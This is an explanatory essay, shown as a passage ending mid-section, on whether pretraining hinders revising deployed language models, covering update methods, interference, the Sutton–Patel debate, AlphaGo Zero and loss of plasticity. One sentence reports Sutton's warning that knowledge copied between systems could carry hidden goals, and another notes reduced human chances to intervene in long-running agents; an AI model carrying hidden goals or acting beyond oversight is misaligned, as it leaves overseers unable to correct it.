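# Does large-scale pretraining foreclose revising AI systems after deployment?

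## What would it mean to revise a deployed model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers do nearly all of this training before release. Afterward the weights usually stay fixed while the world keeps changing, and researchers disagree about whether a system that has to keep learning should start this way at all.

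### From pretraining to release

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction at each position with the token that follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, all in the same set of weights.

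*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of the training sequence for a model with 32 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the model on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. They then trained it on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and on another 100 billion chosen to help it handle long documents.

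The team then post-trained the model. They fine-tuned it on examples of good responses, then on pairs of better and worse ones. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded ones, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. The pretraining stages took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, the processors used for such training. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total comes to $2.75 million.

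Commercial models go through the same two phases. Anthropic (2026) says it pretrained Claude Opus 5.5 on large, varied datasets, then post-trained it to be an effective assistant that behaves in line with the company's written statement of values.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a page for software developers, the weights behind a given model name never change, and an updated version gets a new name. The software around the weights can still change, including the classifiers that screen for unsafe content, which sometimes causes small differences in behaviour.

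A frozen model starts to go out of date before it is released. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of the training data for Claude Fable 5, which came out that June. *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello et al., 2025) describes every such model as a snapshot of the world at the time of its training.

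### Places to make a change

*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) lists 48 techniques for changing a model after training. For a language model, the location of the change matters most, and it can sit in five main places.

The easiest part to revise is the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. Developers put standing instructions in a part of it called the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps use it to supply current information at the start of every conversation, and that the company revises it periodically. One revision, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), describes how the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, three days after releasing them, to comply with US export controls,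 and restored it on 1 July. It adds that the model knows about these events "only from this notice". The same text names an eating-disorder helpline to recommend in place of one that has closed.

A prompt can supply facts and steer behaviour, but it does not change the weights, so the correction lasts only while the text is there. Anthropic's prompt updates do not reach customers who build on the model through its programming interface. The context window, the text a model can take in at once, also has a maximum length, and models use material in it unevenly depending on its position.

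Stored notes and documents get around some of this. Software outside the model keeps a collection of texts and copies the relevant ones into the prompt when a request arrives. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that without such a store, an agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) starts from nothing each time a difficult request comes back. People can read, correct or delete a note, which they cannot easily do with a weight. But a note has an effect only when the software finds it and the model uses it properly. *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that if the weights are fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input.

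A deployed model can learn a good deal from text placed in its input. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 9 billion weights on 109 tasks in four environments, including a single code repository and a single database. Keeping records of the model's earlier attempts in its context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. When they also trained some added weights on the same experience, success reached 51.6%. However, these tasks reward remembering how a particular environment works, which text conveys well. Text preserves practical know-how less reliably. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how condensing an agent's experience into a summary can silently undo an improvement, because the summary omits the reason for it.

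The third place is an adapter, a small set of added weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. It can alter skills and habits as well as facts, it takes up no room in the prompt, and developers can remove it. It does not erase anything in the original weights. An adapter that is switched on takes part in every answer, so its effect is not confined to the subject of the new training.

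Developers can also resume training on all the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a model that went through four stages of continued pretraining, the last of which extended it to longer texts in steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens each. Revisions can also be smaller. After the first release of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. At the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the extra run cost about $226,000, roughly a twelfth as much as the original. This kind of training can change anything in the model, including abilities that nobody meant to change.

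The remaining option is to train a new model from scratch on corrected data. Only this ensures that the unwanted material never enters the weights. Bell and colleagues estimate that repeating the entire training sequence would cost tens of millions of dollars for a model on the scale of GPT-4.5. Strictly speaking, it also replaces the old model instead of revising it.

Hou and colleagues see a consistent trade-off across these options. Changes are easier to make and inspect in outside memory than in the weights, and easier still in the context window, but at each step recall becomes less dependable and there is less room.

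### Three tests of revisability

A revision can succeed in one respect and fail in another, so revisability needs more than one test. The revised model should have learned the new thing, kept its other abilities, and given up whatever the new thing contradicts. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (Li, 2026) adds that revisable learning preserves the capacity for later revision as well as present competence, so by its standard a model that takes one correction perfectly but can never take another is not very revisable.

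Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new data under a fixed training budget, and stability is how well it keeps its earlier abilities while doing so. Methods that protect one often reduce the other. A large loss of earlier abilities is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

Giving up old beliefs is separate from learning new ones, because a model can learn a new fact and keep all its old beliefs, including those the fact makes false. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive and a developer trains a model on the new name. The model might answer correctly when asked who runs the company, yet still name the predecessor when asked who will sign the next annual report.

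*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) reports an updating method that improved on facts that had changed but got worse on facts that had not. The experiment tested eight methods on a model with 8 billion weights, over three rounds of changes drawn from monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. One method, GEPA, repeatedly rewrites the system prompt and keeps the versions that score best. It scored highest of the eight on the changed facts, with an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 of how well answers match the correct ones) of 0.18 in the first round and 0.24 in the third. On the unchanged facts, its score fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

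So GEPA learned the changed facts but failed to keep the unchanged ones, because its procedure rewarded prompts for getting the changed facts right and never checked them on the others. GEPA does not alter the weights, so deleting the new prompt would restore the old behaviour. Cartridges, which compresses documents, and In-place TTT, which makes temporary updates, left the unchanged facts mostly intact but barely improved on the changed ones. All the scores are low and come from one small model, so they are a poor basis for ranking methods. They are enough to show that a single score for "updating" would hide the difference between learning changed facts and keeping unchanged ones.

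### How one correction disturbs another answer

When a revision changes the weights, the main threat to the rest of the model is interference, where an update made for one input alters the output for another. This can happen even in a model with only two weights. Hou and colleagues note that researchers often study forgetting as interference that results from many abilities sharing the same weights.

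A linear model multiplies each number in its input by the corresponding weight and adds up the results. With weights w = (1, 0), it answers 1 for the input a = (1, 0). Suppose that answer is right, and the model must now learn to answer 0 for a different input, b = (0.6, 0.8). Its current answer for b is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is 0.6 too high. The standard correction moves the weights along the direction of b, just far enough to remove the error:

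w = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The answer for b is now 0, as required. The answer for a has dropped from 1 to 0.64, although the correction had nothing to do with a.

If b = (0.1, 0.995) instead, the same procedure lowers the answer for a only to 0.99. The drop is smaller because the two inputs overlap less. Their overlap, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding the products, is 0.1 here and 0.6 in the first case. Because the starting weights happen to equal a, the overlap determines the model's initial error on b. It also determines how much of the correction carries over to a. The drop in the answer for a is therefore the square of the overlap, which is 0.01 here and 0.36 in the first case.

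A smaller correction does less harm but also less good, which illustrates the conflict between stability and plasticity. Making only half the correction in the first case leaves the answer for a at 0.82, but the answer for b is then 0.3 instead of 0.

The model can fit both answers, since the weights (1, −0.75) give exactly 1 for a and 0 for b. The correction did not find these weights because it used only b. Alternating between corrections for a and b moves the weights steadily towards this solution. Replay, the practice of mixing old data into new training, uses the same idea.

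Some spillover is desirable. If b is another way of asking a, their overlap is close to 1, and an update that changes the answer to b should also change the answer to a. An update that changed only the answer to b would leave in place every other answer that the new one contradicts. In large networks, which are not linear, the relevant overlap is between the directions in which two examples would push the weights, and training can change those directions. A useful revision needs them to overlap for facts that depend on each other and not for unrelated facts.

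### Three readings of "foreclose"

The claim that pretraining forecloses later revision could mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence: that revision is impossible, that it is possible but impractical, or that it is possible but developers committed to pretraining will not pursue it.

The strongest claim is that revising a deployed model is impossible. Li proves a similar result for simple, fully specified systems. For example, a system might record two coin tosses, use only the first for its current task, and discard the second. It still performs that task as well as before, but if a later task depends on the second toss, no procedure can recover it from what is left, though storing one more bit would have preserved it. The proof assumes that the system gets no new access to the lost information, which may not hold when a developer has kept the training data or can collect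 more. To show that revising a language model is impossible, one would have to show that the network cannot learn the needed information even when further training supplies it.

The difficulty of revising a deployed model is a matter of degree, and money is only part of it. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, called such models computationally immutable because of the cost of modifying them, but also observed that users were fine-tuning them for new purposes. Revision can also erase abilities and require repeated testing. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls a released model "frozen twice over", since new training puts old knowledge at risk and any change to the weights produces a different file from the one that evaluators tested and certified. Its method avoids the second problem for compressed models by writing new knowledge only into the gaps that rounding leaves,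 so that rounding again reproduces the released file exactly.

Legal duties may add to the burden of revising a model. Afdideh and colleagues note that under the EU's AI Act, fine-tuning another company's model can, depending on context, put the modifier in a role like that of its provider, with the obligations that follow. European Commission guidelines use a threshold of one third of the original training compute, but an edit that takes little compute could fall far below that and still change behaviour substantially. Whether the overall burden is too great depends on the alternative, which might be a new model of the same kind or a system built for continual learning from the start.

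The remaining reading concerns people and institutions, so no experiment on a network can settle it. Varshney and colleagues made a related argument about self-regulation in AI: when a whole field pursues the same leaderboard, it is hard to interrupt, and goals the leaderboard does not measure may suffer. This reading would be more plausible if developers passed over revision methods that work well, and less plausible if they kept investing in updating models after release. From outside, it can be hard to distinguish from the reading about price, since a method tends to stay expensive until someone works on making it cheaper.

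## Is a pretrained model the right place to start?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks a system meant to keep learning should not begin as a language model. He gave his reasons in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel agreed with him that future systems will learn mostly from their own experience, but argued that this learning can start from a pretrained model. He later added to his argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*.

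### What makes an answer right

Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a good prior, meaning reasonable first guesses that experience can refine. Sutton replied that a prior has to be about something. A forecaster who expects rain tomorrow has a prior, because the forecast can be checked against tomorrow's weather. On Sutton's account, a language model choosing its next sentence has no such prior. It has learned what a person might say at that point, but it cannot check from what happens later whether the sentence was right. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, so a learner can check what people told it beforehand. Sutton thinks language models lack this check because they lack a goal. He does not count predicting the next token as a goal, because the prediction does not influence what comes next.

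This is a fair description of pretraining alone, but post-training can supply both a goal and a right answer, because reinforcement learning on mathematics or code rewards answers that pass a test. When Patel mentioned language models' gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he considered mathematics a separate case, closer to planning with known rules than to learning how the physical world responds.

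Patel thinks the useful question is whether imitation helps a model learn from real checks later, and thinks it obviously does. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with ten options and one right choice, and the only reward comes at the end. A system choosing at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts, so training has practically no successes to strengthen. A pretrained model that picks the right option 80% of the time succeeds in 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of its attempts, which is enough to learn from.

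Sutton's answer to distant rewards is temporal-difference learning. The learner trains an estimate of its eventual success and treats any rise in that estimate as an immediate reward. If capturing a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the program credits the capture at once. This helps a lot once the estimates are good, but a program that never wins cannot learn which positions lead to wins. Sutton also expects a learner to build a model of the world from everything it observes, with or without reward. He did not point to a system that had learned to write software this way from a blank start.

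Patel also denies that imitation and reinforcement are different in kind. He describes next-token training as reinforcement learning where each episode is one token long and the reward depends on how well the model predicted the true token. The comparison is reasonable, but next-token training reveals the correct token whatever the model guessed, while a reward only scores the guess. In next-token training, the guess also has no effect on the text that follows, which was Sutton's complaint. Despite these differences, weights trained by imitation can still be a good starting point for training by reward, and they have been on tasks where results can be checked reliably.

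Sutton also argued from how animals learn, observing that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no examples to copy, and that "squirrels don't go to school". Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to trial and error. Patel later pointed out that animals are born with the results of a long period of learning by evolution. A newborn's brain is not a blank network, so animals are good evidence that learning can continue through life, but not that it should start from nothing.

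### Surprise after release

Sutton next objected that a language model in use does not really predict anything, because it does not change when something unexpected happens, such as a user reply it would have rated unlikely. Patel answered that a model can output a prediction of a user's reply, and that a model working on a mathematics problem will often identify a failing approach and switch to another. Sutton was not persuaded that this amounted to learning.

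Patel was talking about storing a change in the context window, and Sutton about storing it in the weights. Tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues showed that a system can gain a lot through its input alone. Sutton has accepted a broad definition of learning in a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), where he and Silver allow a reinforcement learner to adapt either through its weights or in context. In the interview, though, he said that in a continual learner the new information "just goes into the weights".

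Pretraining constantly adjusts the weights in response to surprise. The standard loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token given a probability of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11, while one given 0.01 produces a loss of 4.6 and usually a much larger correction. Developers stop these corrections at release, so Sutton's objection applies to freezing the weights. It would also apply to pretraining if pretrained models learned poorly when the corrections resumed. Experiments on loss of plasticity try to measure whether they do.

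The obvious way to resume them is to fine-tune a model on everything it observes, but Patel says researchers have told him that the most naive version of this works poorly. He suggests letting the model call fine-tuning as a tool and using reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing useful things to teach itself, though he says he is unsure whether this would work.

### A world too large to learn in advance

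In 2024 Khurram Javed and Sutton proposed the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is always much larger than any agent acting in it, so no agent can learn everything beforehand. More computing power does not necessarily close the gap because, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes, it also lets agents sense the world in finer detail, which gives them more to take in. An agent that cannot fit the world into its weights has to keep deciding what to remember and what to forget. In the interview Sutton gave the example of a new employee, who becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues that no training programme could have covered.

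A learner with a single weight shows why limited capacity favours continued learning. The learner moves back and forth between two offices and gives its weight as its answer. The right answer is 1 in one office and −1 in the other, but its input doesn't indicate which office it is in. If the weight is fixed, the best value is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every day.

If the weight instead shifts halfway to the right answer after each day's mistake, its error on the first day in a new office is about 2, because its answer is still close to 1 when it should be −1. The errors on the following days are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the squared errors add up to no more than about 5.3, however long the stay. Over 100 days they average about 0.05, far better than the fixed weight. The adapting weight does better than the fixed one for any stay of six days or more. It does worse for shorter stays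 because it spends most of them correcting for the previous office.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the idea, and in its version the best use of limited capacity is to keep adapting. According to a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), different models converge on the same representation of reality as they improve. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* argues that, if this is right, an agent with broad enough training should transfer to the real world without further learning. But even a perfect understanding of how the world works would not be enough to infer who became a company's chief executive last week, so models need some way to update on facts that arise after training, whichever hypothesis is true.

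None of this requires starting from scratch. The single weight eventually tracks the right answer equally well whether it begins at 0, 1 or 5. A frozen learner could also get both offices right if it had a second weight and an input naming the office. A system prompt or a stored note provides roughly that kind of input. The big world argument is a strong reason to let some part of a system adapt after release, but it doesn't settle what the system should start from.

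Sutton rejects text as the source of training, but he does not object to starting from weights that somebody else has trained. He told Patel that one digital system could learn about the world and developers could then copy it into the next "as a starting place", which he expects to matter much more than learning from people. He also warned that knowledge taken from other copies could contain hidden goals and change the system that receives it. Revisions to his preferred kind of system could therefore also change more than anyone intended.

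### When human knowledge runs out

Sutton and his former student David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, make a different case against relying on human data. They argue that AI developers have used up most of the text good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will, and that this text by definition does not contain new theorems and inventions. Human judges also limit what a model can learn. If a person decides in advance whether an answer is good, the model cannot earn a reward for a better idea that the person fails to appreciate.

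"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes that agents learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, with rewards based on measured results. A fitness assistant's reward might depend on a person's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam scores. To show why contact with the world matters, the paper gives the example of a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago. The model might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it would need experiments to discover the mistake.

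Silver and Sutton's paper is milder about starting points than Sutton was in the interview. One of its main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learners did well in simulators but never extended that success to open-ended problems, while training on human data produced systems with far broader abilities. They want to combine that breadth with learning from experience. A pretrained model trained further on measured results would fit most of what they propose.

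They expect an experienced agent to notice when its behaviour is causing concern and adjust, and they think developers could gradually correct a bad reward by trial and error. They admit that people have fewer chances to step in when an agent acts on its own for long periods. Developers may also find it no easier to make a particular change to a system that keeps changing itself.

Patel accepts that human data is finite and borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who likened it to fossil fuel. Industrial societies needed a cheap, plentiful fuel to get from water wheels to solar panels, and that fuel was not a dead end just because it was non-renewable. The comparison is a good defence of language models as a stage in the history of AI, but it works less well as a defence of building each new system on top of one. Solar panels do not contain the technology they replace,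 whereas a model that goes on learning from experience still carries the weights produced by training on human text. If those weights interfere with later learning, their past usefulness does not solve the problem.

### Getting locked in

Sutton conceded to Patel that there is "never any reason" why starting from human knowledge has to be bad, but said that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad". In his account, people who start that way get locked in, and those with more scalable methods overtake them, though he said he was speculating about the psychology.

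In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI have come from general methods using a lot of computing power, while researchers kept trying to build in their own intuitions, according to a summary in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Language models fit this lesson only in part. Sutton told Patel that they absorb a great deal of human knowledge, which should count against them under the lesson, but that they also improve with more computing, at least until they run out of internet data. He described the lesson as an observation about 70 years of research that need not hold for the next 70.

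This argument is about researchers, so it fits the reading of "foreclose" in which revision is possible but the field does not pursue it. It also depends heavily on history, and both men cite the best-documented episode in that history.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. It had first learned to predict moves from 30 million positions in human expert games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), and then improved by playing against itself. The following year, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, presented AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

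AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and random moves. For each position its network produced p, a probability for every move, and v, an estimate of the result between −1 for a loss and 1 for a win. A search then tried 1,600 simulated continuations and produced a better set of move probabilities, π. Once the game had finished with result z, training adjusted the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

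plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those from the search. With the improved network the search became stronger, which gave the network better targets in the next round.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network only to imitate human players. That network played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The imitating network remained better only at predicting human moves. This comparison of pure imitation with pure experience clearly favours Sutton.

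However, hardly anyone now proposes pure imitation for AI systems. AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel to today's language models, because it trained on human games first and then used the same self-play method as AlphaGo Zero. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

| Version | How training began | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human expert moves | 3,144 |
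| AlphaGo Lee | Human expert moves | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, then AlphaGo Zero's self-play method | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random play | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee, but Master, which started with human data, had already gained 1,119 of those points. Much of that improvement probably came from better network design, since two changes to the architecture were each worth around 600 points in separate tests. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about the effect of human data because the two programs differed in so many other ways.

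The 327-point gap between Master and AlphaGo Zero is better evidence, and it suggests that starting from human games made Master weaker. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and fast simulated games, which AlphaGo Zero did not use, so the human games may account for only part of the gap. Master also played above human level despite starting from human games, winning all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Patel concludes that human data may not do active harm, and that with enough scale it stops helping much.

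The episode is also mixed evidence for lock-in. The method without human data won, as Sutton would predict. But most of the people who developed it had also built the version with human data, and they made the change in about 18 months. AlphaGo Lee already included one step towards the new method, since it learned to evaluate positions from several rounds of its own games.

Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. AlphaGo Zero knew the rules perfectly, so it could work out the exact result of any sequence of moves. Every game had a winner, so even random play produced a useful signal from the start, and self-play gave it an equally skilled opponent throughout. A system learning to help people with legal contracts would have none of these advantages. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objected in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the program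 was not really a blank slate, since its designers had given it the rules, a representation suited to the game and a carefully chosen search method.

Later work did without one of these advantages. MuZero learned a model of the game and used it in its search, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, so it did not need the rules for planning. It still learned by playing millions of games in an environment that produced the correct result of every move with very little computation.

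So AlphaGo Zero shows that a system can reach superhuman ability without human examples when it has a fast, exact simulator and a clear result. It does not show that the same would work where trials are slow and success is hard to define. It is also weak evidence about revision, because the rules of Go never changed. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports another of Marcus's points, that the program could not handle variations of the game without further training. Silver and colleagues could have tested revision more directly by changing a rule and measuring whether Master or AlphaGo Zero adapted faster, but they did not.

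"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" reports that AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly, without the catastrophic forgetting that earlier research had suggested. Its training drew on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so it continued to learn from slightly older play. A new network also replaced the current best only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against it. Developers could use both precautions with a pretrained model.

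### Companies building learners without human data

Silver left DeepMind and started Ineffable Intelligence in London to pursue the idea. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in Europe's largest ever seed round, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Two months later it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

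Ineffable Intelligence plans to build a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic movement to new science. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the approach as "No pre-training. No imitation." They work for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the investment, so they have a stake in the company's success. Kahn's report from September covers six senior hires, four of them former DeepMind colleagues of Silver's, and includes no research results. So far, the company's funding shows that investors will put a great deal of money into this approach, which is some evidence that the field is not completely locked into language models.

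Huang and Lin say the superlearner will act "in a world built to teach it", which is in tension with the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so any approximation of it needs constant updating. A long period of training in a constructed world would also be a kind of pretraining, with experience in place of text. If the superlearner were then frozen, or proved hard to change outside that world, its developers would face much the same problem as language model developers.

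Sutton and Javed have started a company, Oak Lab, in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes it as an attempt to build on the big world hypothesis, with agents that learn from experience while running and need far less computing. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes the underlying design. Every component keeps learning, and each weight has its own step size, which controls how far the weight moves in response to an error. The system learns these step sizes too, so in principle it can protect weights that hold settled knowledge while others change quickly.

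Oak Lab needs such methods because experience alone does not prevent interference. Sutton told Patel that deep learning generalises badly and is prone to catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary deep networks have both problems whatever they start from. According to Sequoia Capital, he has since called forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. If he is right, and those ideas also work on a network pretrained on text, one of the main practical reasons for not starting with such a network would disappear.

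### Discoveries by models that started from human text

In June 2026 Sutton made the stronger claim that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own output, and so cannot make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Mathematics has since provided strong evidence against this claim, and some evidence already existed when he made it.

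In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

In October Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Checking every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Known algorithms were faster, but their exponents still grew in proportion to n, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm could avoid this. The new algorithm's exponent shrinks as a fraction of n as n grows, which refutes the hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

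Neither result was in existing human writing, so a model that begins with human text can go beyond it. Finding a new algorithm unaided also involves rejecting many ideas that do not work. The results do not refute the weaker claim in Silver and Sutton's paper, that imitation alone will not get past human knowledge, because both companies follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. They also fit the exception Sutton made for mathematics in the interview, since a proof is either valid or not and a model can check its steps without waiting for feedback from the world. The results are weaker evidence about fields such as medicine, where testing an idea may take years.

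The results so far favour Patel's view that a pretrained model is the right place to start. He argued that a model trained on human text would be good enough at hard problems for reinforcement learning to improve it further, and these models have now solved problems that people could not. No system that started from scratch has a comparable record outside games and other narrow tasks.

But discovering something and being revisable are different abilities. A model can find a proof while its weights stay frozen, because it does the work in the text it generates. When the session ends, the proof is saved only in a file, and without that file the same model would have to find the proof again.

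The 3-SAT result also shows how much a proper revision would involve. For more than two decades, computer scientists used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm, and a model trained on their papers will have learned those conclusions along with the hypothesis. To revise the model, developers would have to get it to stop using any argument that depends on the hypothesis, while still using those that depend only on P ≠ NP, which remains an open question. Finding the algorithm does not revise the model that found it, which could still cite the hypothesis in a new session as a reason why some other problem must be hard.

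## Does long pretraining reduce a network's ability to learn?

Much of the evidence on loss of plasticity comes from small image classifiers. The most direct test on language models dates only from June 2026 and used models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Resuming from old weights

A company that receives new data every day would like to keep training its existing network instead of starting again. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested whether this works as well. They trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then continued training it on the whole collection. A second network started from random weights and trained on the whole collection throughout. Both fit their training images perfectly, but the second network did better on images that neither had seen.

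With Adam, a common training algorithm, an 18-layer network scored 78.0% after a fresh start and 74.4% after resuming from the old weights. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the scores were 41.4% and 35.0%. On photographs of house numbers, an easier task, this network scored almost the same either way. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, lost very little from resuming on any of the datasets.

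Both halves of the data came from the same source, so a shift in the data cannot explain the gap. A few passes over the first half were enough to do damage. Some combinations of learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights) and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting over. The final weights also barely resembled the old ones, which suggests that the network had lost the benefit of its earlier training.

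Ash and Adams noticed that when training resumes, unfamiliar images produce much larger corrections than familiar ones. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. With λ = 0.6, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.3 plus noise. The network still mostly gives the same answers, but with less confidence, so familiar and unfamiliar images again produce corrections of similar size. In a test where images arrived 1,000 at a time, λ = 0.6 matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch in much less time.

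They also trained networks on one collection of images and then on part of a different one. Pretraining often helped when there was little new data, but with enough new data a network trained from scratch frequently did better. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) found a similar crossover in models that classify molecules. It called the effect ossification, a term that *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) had used in asking whether pretraining can harm a model. Most revisions of a deployed language model use a tiny fraction as much data as pretraining, so they fall in the range where pretraining helps.

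### Thousands of tasks in a row

Resuming training once lowers performance by a few percentage points. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues studied what happens when a network has to resume training thousands of times.

Their main experiment trains a network on a sequence of tasks, each of which is to tell apart two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first task might be cats and houses, and the next stop signs and school buses. For each pair, the network made 250 passes over 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks do not get harder, so falling scores mean the network is learning less well. Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, and at some learning rates they did worse.

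A second experiment trained a network on five classes from CIFAR-100 and then added five more at a time. At first the network benefited from its earlier training and beat networks retrained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs.

In the third, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers have also used to post-train language models. The team changed the floor's friction every 2 million steps, and the robot walked worse after each change. When the friction stayed the same, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. A reinforcement learner's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so that data can keep changing even in a fixed environment.

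Dohare and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a new way for each new task, and found three changes inside networks that had lost plasticity. More units, the simple functions that make up a layer, stopped responding to any input. A unit whose output never changes passes no corrections back to its weights. The average weight also grew, which tends to slow learning. Finally, the units became more redundant, so that a few of them could do what a whole layer did.

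### Resetting little-used units

Continual backpropagation, the remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps restoring some of the randomness that a network has at the start. It is the "continual backprop" that Sutton now hopes to build on. After every update, the algorithm revises a running estimate u of how much each unit contributes:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit with an output of 0.2 and outgoing weights of 0.1 and −0.3 contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A unit with an output of 1.5 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35.

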